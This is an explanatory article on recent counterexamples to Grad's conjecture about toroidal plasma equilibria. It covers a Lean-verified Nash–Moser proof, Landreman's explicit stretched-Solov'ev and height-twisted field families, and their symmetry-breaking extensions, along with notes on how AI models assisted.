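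The result is a uniform estimate, in which one set of bounds limits the size of the correction no matter how many waves it contains. The bounds hold for every plasma shape near the starting one, and they don't depend on how many cells will later form the ring. If they did, a correction that looked harmless for 1,000 cells might grow out of control for a million.

### What a Nash–Moser argument does

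Even with these bounds, the ordinary Newton method fails because every step loses some smoothness. Controlling a given number of derivatives of the correction requires controlling more derivatives of the error it removes. These losses add up, and after many steps no controlled derivatives remain.

John Nash found a way round this problem in the 1950s, while proving that curved spaces can fit inside flat space without stretching. Jürgen Moser later turned the idea into a general method. After each Newton step, the method smooths the correction a little, which restores the lost derivatives but introduces a new error. It smooths less at each step. Newton's method reduces the error so quickly (in the example of the square root, from 0.09 to 0.002 to 0.000002) that it overcomes the errors from smoothing, and the sequence converges to an exact, smooth solution.

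Unlike an ordinary argument about small changes, this method requires solving a new linear equation at every step, because each step moves to a new shape. The loss of smoothness must also stay within a fixed limit. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues therefore needed bounds that hold for all nearby shapes, not just the starting plasma.

The method gives an exact solution in the bent cell for every sufficiently small ε. They set ε to 1/N only at the end, so that each cell covers exactly one N-th of the circle and N copies close into a ring. If ε were 1/100.5, 100 cells would leave a gap and the 101st would overlap the first.

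They still had to rule out that distant parts of the ring run into each other. They compared the finished ring with an undistorted one near the circle that forms the magnetic axis, and showed that the difference is too small for two separate points of the plasma to end up in the same place.

### What Lean checked

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also published a proof of the main theorem in Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The whole theorem passed this check, including the claims about symmetry and about neighbouring solutions. The proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

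The kernel does not check whether a definition means what its name suggests. If someone defined "equilibrium" so loosely that a field of zero everywhere qualified, Lean would accept true but worthless theorems about it. People therefore have to read the definitions. To make this easier, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues put the statement and all the definitions missing from Lean's mathematical library into one short file, and they explain them line by line in the paper. To keep the file readable, they replaced two proofs with "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Lean. Both proofs are in a companion file.

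The definition of an equilibrium requires that forces balance and the field has zero divergence at every point inside the torus, and that the field runs along the outer surface. The symmetry test covers all rotations, reflections and shifts of space, with and without a reversal of the field. A motion passes exactly when it is one of the N rotations. The definition of isolation counts all the trivial copies described above as the same plasma, along with plasmas that differ only in how their points are labeled.

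The Lean check settles whether the theorem is true, but not whether it refutes Grad's conjecture. Readers can judge that from the comparison in the table, without following the proof.

### What the AI systems did

In their disclosure, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues state that they set up the problem and the roadmap for the proof in July 2026, and that AI models then filled in technical details and produced the Lean code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and newer models helped in the late stages.

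The work took about two months. The Lean check is especially valuable for a proof made this way. The argument is a long chain of estimates, and the constants must come in the right order because some depend on others. A single wrong bound could invalidate everything after it, and a human referee might need months to find the mistake. Lean's kernel checks each step the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

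### Limits of the counterexamples

In these rings, every field line circles the magnetic axis the short way and closes without going the long way round the ring. The rotational transform is therefore infinite, whereas a stellarator needs field lines that go round both the short way and the long way.

Physicists call the straight version with circular cross-sections a Z-pinch, one of the oldest ideas for a fusion device. A current flows along the plasma, and the magnetic field it produces squeezes the plasma from all sides. Z-pinches tend to kink or break up very quickly. The theorem does not establish whether the bent version is any more stable.

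The field lines shrink to points on the magnetic axis, so the field is zero there, and the hottest part of the plasma would sit where the field is weakest. Beta, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, is therefore high. In the straight starting solution, with zero pressure at the edge, the plasma pressure averages 1/2 and the magnetic pressure 1/4, so beta is 200 per cent. In Landreman's example it is 3.5 per cent.

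The refutation also does not resolve Grad's deeper objection, which concerned field lines that cover a whole surface. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues refuted the conjecture as mathematicians had stated it, but using the kind of plasma that worried Grad least.

The proof works only for large N. It shows that a threshold N₀ exists but doesn't give its value, so nobody knows how large N must be. For a fixed cell length, the ring's radius grows in proportion to N while the tube's thickness stays the same, so the rings are thin, more like a bicycle tyre than a doughnut. The paper's drawing with eight cells is only a sketch of the construction.

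The cross-section may also depart only slightly from a circle. One explicit choice of constants in the proof makes ρ smaller than one part in 16 million, and the long and short axes of the ellipses then differ by about the same proportion. Larger values may also work, but the proof gives no guaranteed minimum. Even a minute asymmetry is enough to refute the conjecture if the solution is exact.

There is also no formula for the field or the pressure in the finished ring. The Nash–Moser method produces them as the limit of infinitely many corrections, so one cannot compute the field at a given point just by putting in numbers. Landreman's solutions, which also have a finite rotational transform, do allow this.

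## What exact solutions did Matt Landreman find with GPT-6 Astra Pro?

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues proved that equilibria without Grad's symmetries exist, but they gave no formula for one. Later in September 2026, Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, published explicit formulas for two families of equilibria. Those in both families are smooth rings with nested flux surfaces, and their field lines go round the ring the long way as well as the short way, as they must in a stellarator. ι equals 2 on every surface in one family and changes from surface to surface in the other, which is the case Grad's argument was about.

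Earlier formulas for asymmetric rings were approximate. One method, which Mercier used in 1964, expands the equations in the distance from the magnetic axis, so it is accurate only for thin rings. Another adds a small disturbance to an axisymmetric plasma. Landreman's formulas are exact for fairly thick rings that are far from axisymmetric.

### A plasma with simple tension

The ι = 2 family starts from one of Solov'ev's axisymmetric solutions of the Grad–Shafranov equation, with the flux function

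Ψ₀ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z²

The field B₀ of this plasma has three components: 2Z/R pointing away from the vertical axis, 1 − R² pointing upwards, and √(1 − 4Ψ₀)/R pointing the long way around the plasma. Only the third is nonzero on the circle R = 1, Z = 0, so this circle is the magnetic axis.

A pressure can balance the magnetic force, which equals (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2), only if the whole expression is the gradient of some function. The last term already is one, so the tension (B·∇)B must be one too. In Solov'ev's plasma the tension is remarkably simple:

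(B₀·∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z)

The vertical component is the product of two rates. The upward field, 1 − R², changes at the rate −2R as R increases, and a point moving along the field moves outwards at the rate 2Z/R, so the vertical component is −4Z. The complete vector is the gradient of −(x² + y² + 4z²)/2.

### Why force balance survives the stretch

Landreman chooses a number ε between 0 and 1. He stretches the plasma in the x direction by a = √(1+ε) and compresses it in the y direction by b = √(1−ε), leaving heights unchanged. Each field vector moves with its point, and its x and y components scale by a and b, respectively.

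The stretched field still has zero divergence. Its x component is a times as large, but it varies over distances a times as long, so its rate of change along x stays the same. The same reasoning applies to y.

The tension is also still −(x, y, 4z), for a similar reason. Before the stretch, its x component at any point was −x. The stretch multiplies both this component and the x coordinate by a, so the component still equals minus the coordinate. The same is true of the y component, with b in place of a.

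Most fields would not survive this treatment. Stretching usually turns a gradient into something that is no longer a gradient, and then no pressure can balance the force. Here each component of the tension depends only on its own coordinate, which prevents the problem. With Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2, the force becomes

(∇×B)×B = −∇(Q + |B|²/2)

so a pressure equal to a constant minus Q + |B|²/2 balances it exactly.

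Written out in full, the stretched field is

B = ( [2zx − (a/b)Fy]/s , [2zy + (b/a)Fx]/s , 1 − s )

with s = x²/a² + y²/b² and F = √(1 − (1−s)² − 4z²). The formula needs nothing beyond arithmetic and square roots.

At ε = 0 nothing is stretched and the plasma is axisymmetric. As ε grows, the plasma becomes gradually less axisymmetric. The plasmas therefore form the kind of family that Grad said in 1985 did not exist.

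### Three springs

Imagine a point that moves along a field line with velocity B. Its acceleration is (B·∇)B, which is the tension, so its three coordinates obey

ẍ = −x, ÿ = −y, z̈ = −4z

where each dot stands for one derivative with respect to time. These are the equations of three separate weights on springs, each pulled back towards zero in proportion to its displacement. The vertical spring is four times as stiff as the other two, so its weight oscillates twice as fast. The frequencies are 1, 1 and 2.

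After a time of 2π, x and y have each completed one oscillation and z has completed two, so the point is back where it began. Seen from above, it has gone once round an ellipse centred on the vertical axis. Every field line therefore closes after one trip the long way round, and every trip takes the same time. The integral of dℓ/|B| is thus 2π for all lines, and the Hamada condition holds.

In the axisymmetric plasma, (R² − 1)/2 and z measure how far the point lies outside and above the magnetic axis. Together they trace a circle twice during one trip, so the point makes two short-way turns and ι = 2.

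For the stretched plasmas, Landreman increases ε gradually from zero and follows one field line. The line always closes after one trip, so its number of short-way turns is a whole number. That number could change only if the line crossed the magnetic axis at some ε. The line never does, because it stays on a flux surface with a fixed, nonzero flux label, so its ι remains 2.

### The surfaces regroup

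The stretched plasma has the same field lines as Solov'ev's, apart from the stretching, but they lie on different pressure surfaces. This difference comes from the energies of the springs. Each coordinate's spring has a constant energy, equal to half the sum of the velocity squared and the stiffness times the displacement squared. The three energies add up to Q + |B|²/2, which determines the pressure, so a pressure surface consists of all the field lines with the same total energy.

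Stretching multiplies the x spring's energy by 1 + ε and the y spring's by 1 − ε. Two lines with equal total energy before the stretch usually have different totals afterwards, so they end up on different surfaces.

Landreman labels each field line with two numbers, u and v. In Solov'ev's plasma, lines on the same surface have the same value of u² + v². In the stretched plasma they have the same value of

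ψ = (u + ε/2)² + v²

On a graph of u against v, the old surfaces are circles around the origin and the new ones are circles around the point (−ε/2, 0). After the stretch, the field line at that point is the magnetic axis and the old axis is an ordinary line. The lines can be regrouped into new surfaces because they are closed curves. A line that covered a whole surface could not also lie on a different one.

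From above, the new axis looks like a circle of radius √(1 − ε²), but it is no longer flat. Its height is (ε/2) sin 2ζ, where ζ runs from 0 to 2π along the axis, so it rises and falls twice per circuit, like the rim of a saddle.

### A worked example

Landreman's main illustration uses ε = 1/2, so that a = 1.225 and b = 0.707. The magnetic axis crosses the x-axis at √0.75 = 0.866. At this point y and z are zero, which gives s = 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 and F = √(1 − 0.25) = 0.866. The field formula then gives

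B_x = 0

B_y = (0.707/1.225) × 0.866 × 0.866 / 0.5 = 0.866

B_z = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The flux label confirms that the point lies on the axis:

ψ = (x² + y² + 4z² + |B|² − 2 + ε²)/4 = (0.75 + 1 − 2 + 0.25)/4 = 0

Landreman takes ψ = 1/64 for the outer surface of the plasma, though the formula allows any value below (1−ε)²/4, which is 1/16 here. If the pressure is zero at the outer surface, then p = 2(1/64 − ψ). The same steps give the values at the two points where the outer surface crosses the positive x-axis.

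| Point on the x-axis | x | B | Field strength | ψ | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner edge | 0.612 | (0, 0.935, 0.750) | 1.199 | 1/64 | 0 |
| Magnetic axis | 0.866 | (0, 0.866, 0.500) | 1.000 | 0 | 1/32 |
| Outer edge | 1.061 | (0, 0.791, 0.250) | 0.829 | 1/64 | 0 |

The field is stronger on the inner side of the ring, as in a tokamak. But the ring's width varies along its length, whereas in an axisymmetric ring it would be constant. The width is 0.449 along the x-axis and only 0.145 a quarter of the way round, along the y-axis, where the plasma extends from 0.791 to 0.935.

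The plasma's average pressure is 1/64, half the pressure on the axis. The average of |B|² is 1 − ε²/2 + 1/64, or 57/64. Since the magnetic pressure is |B|²/2, the average beta is

β = 2 × (1/64) / (57/64) = 2/57

or about 3.5 per cent.

By Landreman's volume formula, his ring has the same volume as one with a circular cross-section, the same major radius of 0.866 and a tube radius of 1/8, about a seventh of the major radius. The rings of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues are much thinner. Their field also vanishes on the magnetic axis, whereas *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* points out that Landreman's fields vanish nowhere.

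### A field that turns with height

For his family of solutions with varying ι, Landreman assumes that the horizontal part of the field keeps the same strength along any vertical line, while its direction turns at a steady rate λ with height. The vertical part rises and falls with height like a sine wave.

With this assumption, the field on one horizontal plane determines the field everywhere else. As Issan and colleagues explain, the three-dimensional force balance reduces to a differential equation in x and y alone, which has an exact solution. Complex numbers make the result compact, because a single complex number can hold both horizontal components:

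B_x + iB_y = e^(−iλz) · i sin Ξ / (2K)

B_z = (1/λ) · Re[e^(−iλz) cos Ξ]

Here i is the square root of −1, Re means the real part, and multiplying by e^(−iλz) turns an arrow clockwise through the angle λz. K and Ξ depend only on x and y and on two constants, ε and S:

K² = (x − iy)² + ε and Ξ = (x + iy)K + π/2 − S

The vertical part of the tension depends only on the height. For a point that moves along a field line with velocity B, it gives

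z̈ = −sin(2λz)/(2λ)

Substituting θ = 2λz turns this into θ̈ = −sin θ, the equation of a pendulum. The height therefore changes along every field line like the angle of a pendulum, whereas in the ι = 2 family it changes like the displacement of a weight on a spring.

The flux label is again an energy:

ψ = [sin²(λz) + (λB_z)²]/2

This is a quarter of the pendulum's energy. The first term depends on how far the pendulum has swung from its lowest point, and the second on its speed. A flux surface consists of all the field lines whose pendulums have the same energy, and the pressure falls from the axis outwards in proportion to that energy. On the magnetic axis the pendulum hangs still, so the axis stays at height zero.

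The axis is an ellipse when seen from above. The constant S sets its area, πS, and ε sets how elongated it is. At ε = 0 it is a circle and the whole plasma is axisymmetric. The third constant, λ, sets the vertical size of the plasma and the size of its pressure differences, but has no effect on ι. The formulas break down on the straight segment between the two foci of the ellipse, so the plasma must be thin enough not to reach it.

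In Landreman's numerical example, ε = 2, S = 1 and the outer surface is at ψ = 1/200. The axis is then about 2.4 times as long as it is wide. ι is 2.28690 on the axis and 2.2878 at the outer surface. Both values come from numerical integration, because this family has no closed formula for ι.

### Why it matters that ι varies

Those two values differ by only about one part in 2,500, but Grad's argument applies to any variation. The fraction 167/73, for example, lies between 2.28690 and 2.2878. On the surface with this value of ι, a field line closes after 73 trips the long way round and 167 turns the short way. Infinitely many other fractions lie in the same range, each with its own Hamada condition.

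The ι = 2 family avoids this difficulty because all its lines close after one trip. Grad's deeper objection concerned lines that cover whole surfaces, and the family with varying ι contains such lines. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* calls this second family remarkable and notes that rational and irrational surfaces coexist in it.

One plasma can satisfy infinitely many conditions because all the lines on a flux surface have pendulums of equal energy, and a pendulum's period depends only on its energy. One swing, there and back, corresponds to one turn the short way round. If the lines on a rational surface close after m short-way turns, each takes m periods to return to its starting point, wherever on the ring it began. That time is the integral of dℓ/|B|, so the Hamada condition holds. Issan and colleagues did this calculation for a larger family that includes Landreman's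 and confirmed the condition on every rational surface.

The vertical motion in Landreman's plasma follows the same law everywhere on the ring, and this single property therefore satisfies all these conditions. It isn't a symmetry of the plasma, whose shape and field strength still change along the ring.

Drivas and colleagues suggested a narrower conjecture in 2025, which covers only fields whose lines fill almost every surface. The family refutes this conjecture too if ι keeps changing from one surface to the next, as Landreman's numbers indicate, because rational surfaces are then rare in the way fractions are rare among all numbers.

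Landreman presents both families as counterexamples only to the strict version stated by Cardona and colleagues, in which every equilibrium with nested tori must be axisymmetric. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* also counts them as counterexamples to the 2020 wording.

The solutions are not yet stellarator designs. Engineers normally choose the shape of the outer surface and the pressure profile and then compute the field, but Landreman's formulas fix both apart from a few constants. In the solutions' axisymmetric limits, the field also gets its twist from a current in the plasma, as in a tokamak, rather than from the shape of the coils. The paper does not examine stability. For stellarator research, Landreman concludes only that physicists can now be sure perfect flux surfaces are possible in principle in a plasma far from axisymmetry.

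### What GPT-6 Astra Pro contributed

Landreman writes in the acknowledgements that the solutions "were discovered using the artificial intelligence model GPT-6 Astra Pro". He also used the model to draft parts of the manuscript, and confirmed all the equations by hand. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released shortly before. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

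The two-sentence disclosure does not describe the prompts, the length of the search or any failed attempts. It also does not specify whether Landreman or the model had the idea of stretching a Solov'ev field, or of letting the field turn with height. It establishes that the model played a central part in the discovery, but not how much the model found without guidance.

A physicist can check the solutions by hand, regardless of how they were found, by differentiating the formulas and substituting the results into the two equilibrium equations. Landreman's paper does this in less than a page for each family. The solutions don't need a Lean check like the one behind the much longer proof by Gómez-Serrano and colleagues. Guessing formulas that work is far harder than confirming them, which makes this kind of problem well suited to an AI model.

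Landreman also checked the formulas numerically, and published scripts that compute the same plasmas with an equilibrium code and compare the results. He gives averages of the pressure and field strength in the form used by VMEC, a widely used stellarator code, so that other researchers can repeat the comparison. Nathan Duignan and Daniel Ginsberg, who had both worked on Grad's conjecture, commented on the manuscript. Landreman declares that he consults for Type One Energy, which is developing stellarators.

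### The questions he left open

At least three families of exact solutions were now known, counting that of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, and Landreman thought it likely that there were more. He ended the paper with suggestions for what to look for:

- **Other numbers of field periods.** Both of his families have two, while Wendelstein 7-X has five.
- **A constant, irrational ι.** In such a plasma no field line off the axis would close, so the Hamada condition would never come into play.
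- **No stellarator symmetry.** Codes that can compute plasmas without this symmetry need exact solutions without it as tests.
- **Vacuum fields.** These have no current inside the ring, and so no pressure differences either. A stellarator's coils produce such a field before there is any plasma, and Landreman wrote that nobody knew whether an exact one could have nested toroidal surfaces without axisymmetry.
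- **Force-free fields.** Here a current flows, but only along the field lines, so it exerts no force. The same question about nested surfaces was open for them.
- **Exact quasisymmetry.** Nobody had found an equilibrium that has this property exactly without being axisymmetric. There is some reason for doubt. When Garren and Boozer imposed quasisymmetry on an expansion around the magnetic axis in 1991, they found more conditions than unknowns from the third order onwards.

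Other researchers took up several of these questions within weeks. Issan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini Landreman's paper and a list of the open questions it raised, and they obtained solutions that answer the question about stellarator symmetry.

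## What did the paper written with Gemini 4 Argon add?

Both of Landreman's families have stellarator symmetry, and he had asked for explicit solutions without it. In early October 2026, Opal Issan, Jonathan Citrin and Brendan Tracey of Google DeepMind published some in a paper with Landreman. They added one adjustable number to each family, τ₀ to the one with ι = 2 and τ₁ to the one in which ι varies. Setting either number to zero gives Landreman's original solutions for that family, and any other value breaks the symmetry.

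It wasn't obvious that such formulas existed. Stellarator symmetry pairs each point of the plasma with a partner, and if the forces balance at one point, they also balance at its partner. Without the symmetry, the field has to satisfy the equations at both points separately. The earlier rings of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also lack stellarator symmetry, but they have an infinite rotational transform and no formula.

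### An extra term in Solov'ev's plasma

Landreman made his ι = 2 family by stretching one of Solov'ev's axisymmetric plasmas. That plasma looks the same above and below its middle plane, because its flux function contains the height Z only as Z². Issan and colleagues add a term that changes sign with Z:

Ψ₀ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z² + τ₀R²Z

The new term adds nothing to the left side of the Grad–Shafranov equation. Its second derivative in R and its first derivative in R divided by R both equal 2τ₀Z, and the equation subtracts one from the other. Its second derivative in Z is zero. The pressure and the long-way field can therefore depend on Ψ₀ as before, and the new plasma is still an axisymmetric equilibrium.

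The stretch works only if each component of the tension (B·∇)B depends on its own coordinate alone. The extra term could easily have spoiled this, because it mixes R and Z. The field's outward component is now 2Z/R + τ₀R, and its upward component is 1 − R² − 2τ₀Z. The upward component changes at the rate −2R as one moves outwards and −2τ₀ as one moves upwards, so the vertical tension is

−2R(2Z/R + τ₀R) − 2τ₀(1 − R² − 2τ₀Z) = −4(1 − τ₀²)Z − 2τ₀

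The terms with R² cancel, leaving only the height. A similar calculation gives −(1 − τ₀²)x and −(1 − τ₀²)y for the horizontal components. So the three springs from Landreman's solution remain, but each is weaker by the factor 1 − τ₀², and the vertical one now pulls towards a point below the middle plane, at height −τ₀/(2(1 − τ₀²)). The springs pull inwards only if τ₀ lies between −1 and 1.

Stretching by a in the x direction and b in the y direction then gives an exact equilibrium for the same reason as before. The field is

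B = ( [2z/s + τ₀]x − (a/b)Fy/s , [2z/s + τ₀]y + (b/a)Fx/s , 1 − s − 2τ₀z )

with s = x²/a² + y²/b² as before and F = √(1 − (1−s)² − 4z² − 4τ₀sz). Setting τ₀ = 0 turns this into Landreman's formula.

### Testing the symmetry at two points

Stellarator symmetry pairs the point (x, y, z) with (x, −y, −z) and requires B_z to be the same at both. The two points also have the same s, because s contains only the squares of x and y. So it is enough to compare

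B_z = 1 − s − 2τ₀z

at heights z and −z. Take τ₀ = 0.5, s = 1 and z = 0.1. At the first point, B_z = 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. At its partner, B_z = 1 − 1 + 0.1 = +0.1. The values differ, so the field doesn't have the symmetry. With τ₀ = 0 both would be zero.

This test uses a half-turn about a line at height zero, but a plasma with τ₀ = 0.5 sits lower, around a height of −1/3. The formula also rules out symmetry about a lower line, because two points with the same s, at a distance d above and below any chosen height, have values of B_z that differ by 4τ₀d. Choosing a different direction for the line does not make the plasma symmetric either. Seen from above, the magnetic axis is now an ellipse, and a half-turn about a horizontal line maps an ellipse onto itself only if the line lies along one of its two axes, which here are the x and y directions. Both half-turns leave s unchanged, so the comparison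 applies to both.

The half-turn about the x-axis changes the plasma with τ₀ into the plasma with −τ₀. The two have the same volume, pressure and field strength, but they are the same plasma only when τ₀ = 0.

### What τ₀ changes

The table compares Landreman's worked example, which has ε = 0.5 and its outer surface at ψ = 1/64, to the plasma with the same ε and ψ but τ₀ = 0.5.

| Property | τ₀ = 0 | τ₀ = 0.5 |
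|---|---|---|
| Rotational transform ι | 2 | 2 |
| Magnetic axis seen from above | circle of radius 0.866 | ellipse with semi-axes 1.118 and 0.957 |
| Height of the magnetic axis | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.583 to −0.083 |
| Pressure on the axis | 1/32 | 1/24 |
| Enclosed volume | 0.267 | 0.411 |
| Average beta | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The volume is

V = 2π²abψ / (1 − τ₀²)^(3/2)

With τ₀ = 0.5, the denominator is 0.75^(3/2) = 0.650, and 0.267/0.650 = 0.411. For a pressure that falls to zero at the outer surface, the average beta is

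β = 2ψ / (κ − κ²ε²/2 + ψ), with κ = 1 − τ₀²

Here κ = 0.75, so β = 0.03125 / (0.75 − 0.0703 + 0.0156) = 0.045.

Beta is higher because the comparison holds the label ψ fixed, and the same ψ now marks a larger plasma with a larger pressure difference between axis and edge. The increase therefore does not indicate better confinement. If one instead chooses ψ to keep the volume at 0.267, beta falls to about 2.9 per cent.

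The magnetic axis still rises and falls twice per circuit by the same 0.25, but its high points have moved along the ring. At τ₀ = 0, the magnetic axis crosses its average height on the x and y axes, as the half-turn requires. At τ₀ = 0.5, it is 0.125 above its average height when it crosses the x-axis. In Solov'ev's plasma before the stretch, the cross-sections near the magnetic axis are almost circular. The term τ₀R²Z turns them into slanted ovals, whose tops lean towards the hole of the ring when τ₀ is positive.

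ι is still 2 because the argument for Landreman's family carries over. The vertical spring still oscillates exactly twice as fast as the horizontal ones, so every line closes after one trip round the ring.

### A constant that can be complex

In Landreman's second family, the horizontal field turns steadily with height. He wrote it as e^(−iλz)W, where W is a complex number that depends on x and y but not on z. Balancing the vertical force requires

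W·W″ − (W′)² = 1/4

where each prime stands for a derivative with respect to x + iy, with x − iy held fixed. Landreman's solution is W = i sin Ξ/(2K). Substituting it gives (sin²Ξ + cos²Ξ)/4 on the left side, which equals 1/4.

Solving a differential equation leaves a constant of integration free. Here the constant is part of Ξ:

Ξ = (x + iy)K + π/2 − S

Landreman took S to be real. But sin²Ξ + cos²Ξ = 1 also holds when Ξ is complex, and nothing else in the proof of force balance requires S to be real. Issan and colleagues therefore replaced S with S − iτ₁. Any real τ₁ gives an exact equilibrium, as long as the plasma is thin enough to avoid the segment where the formulas break down.

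An angle ζ that runs from 0 to 2π round the ring makes the effect visible. The imaginary part of (x + iy)K is (ε/2) sin 2ζ, and the new constant shifts it to

ν = τ₁ + (ε/2) sin 2ζ

On the magnetic axis, the field strength is proportional to cosh ν divided by a factor that depends on the shape of the ellipse. The hyperbolic cosine has the same value at ν and −ν. The half-turn changes ζ to −ζ, so without τ₁ it changes ν to −ν, and the field strength stays the same. With τ₁, the two values of ν differ in size.

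Issan and colleagues illustrate this family with S = 1.4, ε = 1.2 and λ = 1.6. The half-turn swaps the points (0.68, 1.03, 0) and (0.68, −1.03, 0) on the magnetic axis, so stellarator symmetry would require the same field strength at both.

| τ₁ | Field strength at the first point | Field strength at its partner | ι on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.676 | 0.407 | 2.56 |
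| 1 | 1.044 | 0.438 | 1.99 |

### What τ₁ changes

Changing τ₁ does not move the magnetic axis. As in Landreman's solution, the pendulum that describes a field line's height is at rest on the axis, so z and B_z are both zero there. Where z = 0, B_z is proportional to sin(σ − S) cosh ν, where σ is a coordinate that labels ellipses around the vertical axis. Since cosh ν is never zero, σ must equal S on the magnetic axis whatever τ₁ is, so the axis remains the same flat ellipse. But in the ι = 2 family, τ₀ moves the axis and changes its shape.

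The surfaces around the axis do change. Close to it, a cross-section has the equation

[(σ − S) cosh ν + λz sinh ν]² + (λz)² = 2ψ

The term with sinh ν tilts the oval. In Landreman's solution, ν is zero where the ring crosses the x and y axes, so the cross-sections there are the same above and below the middle plane. Halfway between the axes, the cross-sections tilt one way and then the other, as mirror images. With a nonzero τ₁, the cross-sections on the axes also tilt, and those in between are no longer mirror images.

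ι falls as τ₁ grows, and the pendulums explain why. Their law doesn't contain τ₁, so near the axis one swing takes the same time as before. But the stronger horizontal field carries a point moving with velocity B round the ring faster. The pendulum completes fewer swings per trip, and each swing is one turn the short way. In formula, ι on the axis is √(4S² + ε²) times the average of 1/cosh ν over one circuit. For the example in the table, this average is 0.919 at τ₁ = 0 and 0.653 at τ₁ = 1.

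The same average determines the volume of a thin plasma around the axis. In the example, going from τ₁ = 0 to τ₁ = 1 reduces both this volume and ι on the axis by 29 per cent. For a thicker plasma, with the outer surface at ψ = 0.14, Issan and colleagues calculate the volume and the average beta numerically and find that both decrease steadily as τ₁ moves away from zero in either direction. The volume falls as the cross-sections become narrower, and beta, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, falls as the stronger field raises the magnetic pressure.

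τ₁ also affects the shear, meaning the change of ι from surface to surface. The effect is easiest to calculate in the axisymmetric limit, ε = 0. With S = 1.4 and no τ₁, ι is 2.800 on the axis and 2.789 on the surface ψ = 0.14. With τ₁ = 1, it is 1.815 on the axis and 1.633 on that surface. The twist is weaker overall but varies about 17 times as much.

### The Hamada condition, surface by surface

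Grad's worry applies again when the shear is stronger, because the plasma then contains more surfaces on which ι is a simple fraction. In a slightly asymmetric plasma near the last example, ι passes through 7/4, 5/3 and infinitely many more complicated fractions. On each of these surfaces, T = ∮ dℓ/|B| must be the same for every field line, or the current becomes infinite there.

Huang (2023), in *Structure of Pressure-Gradient-Driven Current Singularity in Ideal Magnetohydrodynamic Equilibrium*, studied such a singularity in a standard test problem, where a small ripple disturbs a plasma at a rational surface. The current grows without limit as one approaches the surface, and a thin sheet of current also forms on the surface itself. The neighbouring flux surfaces crowd together beside this sheet, which steepens the pressure gradient there.

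For the ι = 2 family, the check is short. A point moving with velocity B takes the time T to go once along its line, and the springs fix that time. Their stiffness is 1 − τ₀² in the horizontal directions, so

T = 2π/√(1 − τ₀²)

for every line in the plasma. With τ₀ = 0.5 it is 7.26, compared with 6.28 in Landreman's solution.

In the family with varying ι, lines on different surfaces take different times, and most lines never close. Issan and colleagues use an angle χ that measures progress the short way round. A point moving with velocity B advances in χ at the rate √(1 − 2ψ sin²χ). On a rational surface where the lines close after m turns the short way, the integral is therefore

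T = m ∫₀^2π dχ / √(1 − 2ψ sin²χ)

The right side contains m and ψ, which are the same for all lines on the surface. It doesn't contain ζ, so where a line starts on the ring doesn't matter. It also doesn't contain ε or τ₁, the constants that determine the shape of the plasma and which surfaces are rational. The condition therefore holds on every rational surface, without a separate check for each fraction. One short-way turn takes 6.28 close to the axis and 6.81 on the surface ψ = 0.14.

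Grad expected division by mι − n to produce infinite currents on rational surfaces. The calculation of T explains why this doesn't happen in these plasmas. The part of the field's unevenness that would be divided by zero is itself zero on each such surface. The smoothness of the field also shows that the currents are finite, without using the Hamada condition. The formulas for B are smooth throughout the plasma, including on rational surfaces, so the current density ∇×B is finite and smooth too.

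Other asymmetric plasmas do not necessarily avoid it. *Steady plasma flows in a periodic non-symmetric domain* (2021) points out that plasmas without symmetry generally fail the Hamada conditions if the pressure and ι profiles are chosen freely. The paper recommends weak shear, so that ι equals a simple fraction on few surfaces. Issan and colleagues do not need this precaution, but they cannot choose their profiles freely. Their pressure falls in proportion to ψ, and the constants determine ι.

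### Generalising a known solution

Landreman's formulas are special cases of the new ones. Issan and colleagues kept his two constructions, the stretched Solov'ev plasma and the field that turns with height, and found in each a freedom he had not used. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* describes the result as an extension of Landreman's families that removes stellarator symmetry.

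One family gains extra freedom from a term that the Grad–Shafranov equation permits, and the other from allowing a real constant to be complex. Listing the equation's solutions was not enough to find the term, because most terms that change sign with Z would give a tension that the stretch does not preserve.

The new plasmas are also counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, but it had already been disproved in September. Landreman's two earlier families of plasmas both had stellarator symmetry. Issan and colleagues conclude that explicit solutions with a finite rotational transform don't depend on that symmetry. It can be broken by any small amount, and each of Landreman's plasmas has others close to it that lack the symmetry.

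*An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* notes that both families of new plasmas are still symmetric under a half-turn about the vertical axis. The half-turn changes the signs of x and y together, which leaves s and sin 2ζ unchanged, so neither τ₀ nor τ₁ can break this symmetry. The plasmas therefore have two field periods, like Landreman's.

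## What did Gemini do, and what did the authors do?

Issan and colleagues credit AI agents with proposing the generalised solutions. These solutions come from an extra term in Solov'ev's plasma and a complex constant in the field that turns with height. At the end of their paper, Issan and colleagues describe in seven sentences how they worked.

### Argon and Antigravity

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model that Google built for general use, not for mathematics or fusion. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Google engineer Rao (2026) calls it a "general-purpose physical reasoning model" and shows it controlling robots.

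At first only a small group of testers had access to the model, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October, with Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The fusion paper is dated 7 October, so its authors used the model before its public release.

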